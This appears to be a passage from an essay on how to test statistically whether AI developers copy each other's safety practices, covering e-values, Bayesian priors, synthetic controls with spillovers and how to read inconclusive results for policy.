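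Zhu's corpus has 19 labelled revisions between October 2024 and July 2026. At that pace, reaching 37 independent episodes would take almost three and a half years, even if every revision counted as one.

With this method, unlike with p-values, researchers can check the ratio after every episode and stop when they like. If there is no contagion, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, according to a general result explained in *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026). In this example, the chance is (2/3)^8, or 3.9%.

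That protection depends on the 40% being right. Suppose there is no contagion, but common shocks make the rival follow in 50% of cases. The chance of wrongly reaching 20 to 1 within 40 episodes is then about 21%, and a researcher who never stops is certain to reach it eventually. The most important number in the calculation is therefore how often rivals would make similar changes without contagion, and nobody has measured it well.

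*The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) notes that the average gain per episode is a standard measure of how far apart two predictions are, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Sharper predictions are further apart, and they reduce the number of episodes dramatically:

| Rival follows if contagion | Rival follows if not | Episodes for 20 to 1, on average |
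|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 149 |
| 60% | 40% | 37 |
| 70% | 30% | 9 |
| 60% | 20% | 8 |
| 30% | 5% | 9 |

The last row is the most encouraging for frontier AI. A prediction that a rival will adopt the same unusual exemption may come true only 30% of the time, but it would rarely come true by chance. Predicting that a rival will weaken some commitment within 90 days is nearly useless as a test of whether practices spread, because developers often do that anyway.

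### Splitting, pooling and borrowing

Splitting broad practices into single commitments with their own dates makes such sharp predictions possible, but it doesn't add companies or events. If commitments in the same revision have a correlation of 0.15, ten of them are worth about four independent ones, and no number of them can be worth more than 1/0.15, or about seven. Splitting is more useful for comparisons within a revision, which the registered study uses to remove pressures common to all of a developer's practices.

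Researchers can also pool several practices into one average, which replaces many tests with one. Suppose eight practices have the same amount of random variation and a correlation of 0.15 with each other. Their average has about half the standard deviation of a single practice. If contagion affects all eight equally, its effect is about twice as large relative to random variation, which makes it easier to detect. If contagion affects only one, the effect on the average is an eighth of the original and about a quarter as large relative to random variation, which makes it harder to detect.

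Bayesian models offer a compromise by giving each practice its own β but using data on all the practices to estimate it. Suppose the estimate for biological safeguards is 0.9 with a standard error of 0.4, the average across practices is 0.3, and the true values typically differ from that average by 0.2. The data on biological safeguards then get a weight of 0.2² ÷ (0.2² + 0.4²) = 0.2, and the estimate shrinks to 0.3 + 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.42. This limits the influence of a single chance result, but it would also make a practice that really was unusual look more typical.

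Evidence from other industries can inform the model in the same way, through a prior, which is a range of plausible values for β set before seeing the data. For example, Machokoto, Gyimah and Ntim (2021) found that rivals influence research spending among 4,545 American companies, more strongly where competition is stronger. Cao and colleagues found that rivals also influence social responsibility.

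With so few AI developers, the result can depend mostly on the prior. Suppose the AI data give a β of 0.6 with a standard error of 0.4. Someone whose prior is 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.2, ends at 0.28. Someone whose prior is zero, with the same standard deviation, ends at 0.12. In both cases the prior gets four fifths of the weight. A coefficient estimated for research spending also may not apply to days of safety testing. A Bayesian study should therefore show its results under several priors, including a sceptical one, so that readers can see how much the results depend on the prior.

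### Synthetic controls

Another approach, the synthetic control method, builds a substitute for the missing comparison. To estimate how Google responded to a change at OpenAI, researchers would take a weighted average of other developers' testing, choosing the weights so that the average tracked Google's testing before the change. The estimated effect is any gap that opens between Google's testing and this average afterwards.

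Abadie (2021) warns that the companies in the average must be unaffected by the event. But the units most similar to the one under study are often the most likely to be affected. This problem is especially serious when testing for contagion, because the hypothesis is that Google's closest competitors will respond.

Suppose OpenAI's change leads Google to cut 5 days of testing and Meta to cut 2, and that Meta makes up 60% of the synthetic Google. The synthetic Google falls by 1.2 days, so Google appears to have cut 3.8 days. If Google makes up half of the synthetic Meta, the synthetic Meta falls by 2.5 days, and Meta appears to have added half a day.

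Excluding affected companies from the comparison group may leave no similar ones, and those that remain may have been affected too. The original study of California's 1989 cigarette tax excluded 12 states, but Cao and Dowd (2019), in *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects*, found signs that the tax had affected the other 38 as well. They also warn that the synthetic control method may give more weight to the units that an event is most likely to affect.

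Di Stefano and Mellace (2024), in *The inclusive synthetic control method*, keep those units and solve for all the effects together. In the example, with G and M as the true effects on Google and Meta, the two equations are

G − 0.6·M = −3.8 and M − 0.5·G = 0.5

and their solution is G = −5 and M = −2, the correct answer. The remaining weight in each average must still belong to companies that OpenAI's change did not affect, unless researchers are willing to assume more about how the effect spreads.

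The shortage of data is the more immediate obstacle. Synthetic controls need a long record from before the event, and Abadie notes that small effects are hard to detect with them when the outcome is volatile. Far too few testing windows have been published to provide such a record, and release dates are the only outcome with a record anywhere near long enough.

### Would more companies help?

Adding Chinese and smaller developers looks like the easiest remedy, because moving from four rivals to eleven, three of them highly exposed, lowers the smallest possible p-value from 0.17 to 0.006. Distant companies are also useful as the low-exposure group.

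Chinese and American firms differ in more than exposure. Mosk's Chinese firms were smaller than the American ones, had domestic AI models of their own, and had to report software flaws to a ministry within two days. He could allow for lasting differences because he compared changes over time, and he found no sign that China's rules had changed during his study. A study of AI developers could not assume stable rules, because American policy changed repeatedly in 2026. An American developer's close rivals are also mostly American, so a White House agreement that made them all stricter would look like contagion in a comparison with Chinese companies.

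Researchers can guard against this by exchanging labels only among companies under the same laws. But if that leaves four American rivals, two of them highly exposed, there are again six possible ways to assign the labels, and the other seven companies add nothing to the test. A small developer that releases a model every year or two may also have no chance to respond within the time window.

### What an inconclusive result means

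A study of this size will probably fail to detect contagion even if it exists. If the true β is 0.3 and the standard error is 0.25, about 78% of such studies would find no statistically significant effect. If β were zero, 95% would find none. The likelihood ratio for a null result is therefore 0.78/0.95, or 0.82, so someone who thought contagion was 50% likely would lower that to 45%.

Under the registered plan, the result counts as evidence against contagion only if the entire interval lies below 0.2. Even with an estimate of exactly zero, this requires a standard error of about 0.1, which would take roughly six times as much independent information. Until then, the result is best described as Zhu described a permutation test with p = 0.13, by saying that the data cannot distinguish the difference from chance.

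Governments don't have to wait for proof, because how much evidence they need depends on the harm a wrong decision would do. If a rule imposes a burden of 1 unit and prevents 5 units of harm when contagion is real, it is worth having whenever the probability of contagion is above 20%. A null result that lowers the probability from 50% to 45% would not change that decision. Waiting is also risky if it takes years to collect enough episodes while the models become more dangerous. Some rules would be useful even without contagion. A minimum testing time limits the damage whether developers are copying each other or loosening their practices independently.

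The case for waiting is stronger when a policy works only if safety practices spread between developers. A government that persuades one leading developer to test for longer, and counts on the others to follow, is assuming that β is positive. Asking one company to pause alone relies on the same assumption and is riskier. A rule for everyone avoids that risk, but it is certain to delay useful models. Longer testing may also add little safety if practices are weakening because the tests no longer work.

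A few striking anecdotes should not settle the matter either. If rivals follow in 60% of episodes with contagion and 40% without it, three episodes in which a rival followed give a likelihood ratio of 1.5³, or 3.4. That ratio is correct only if there were no other episodes. If somebody chose the three from ten because they fitted the story, we learn only that rivals followed at least three times in ten. The chance of that is 99% with contagion and 83% without it, so the ratio is 1.2.
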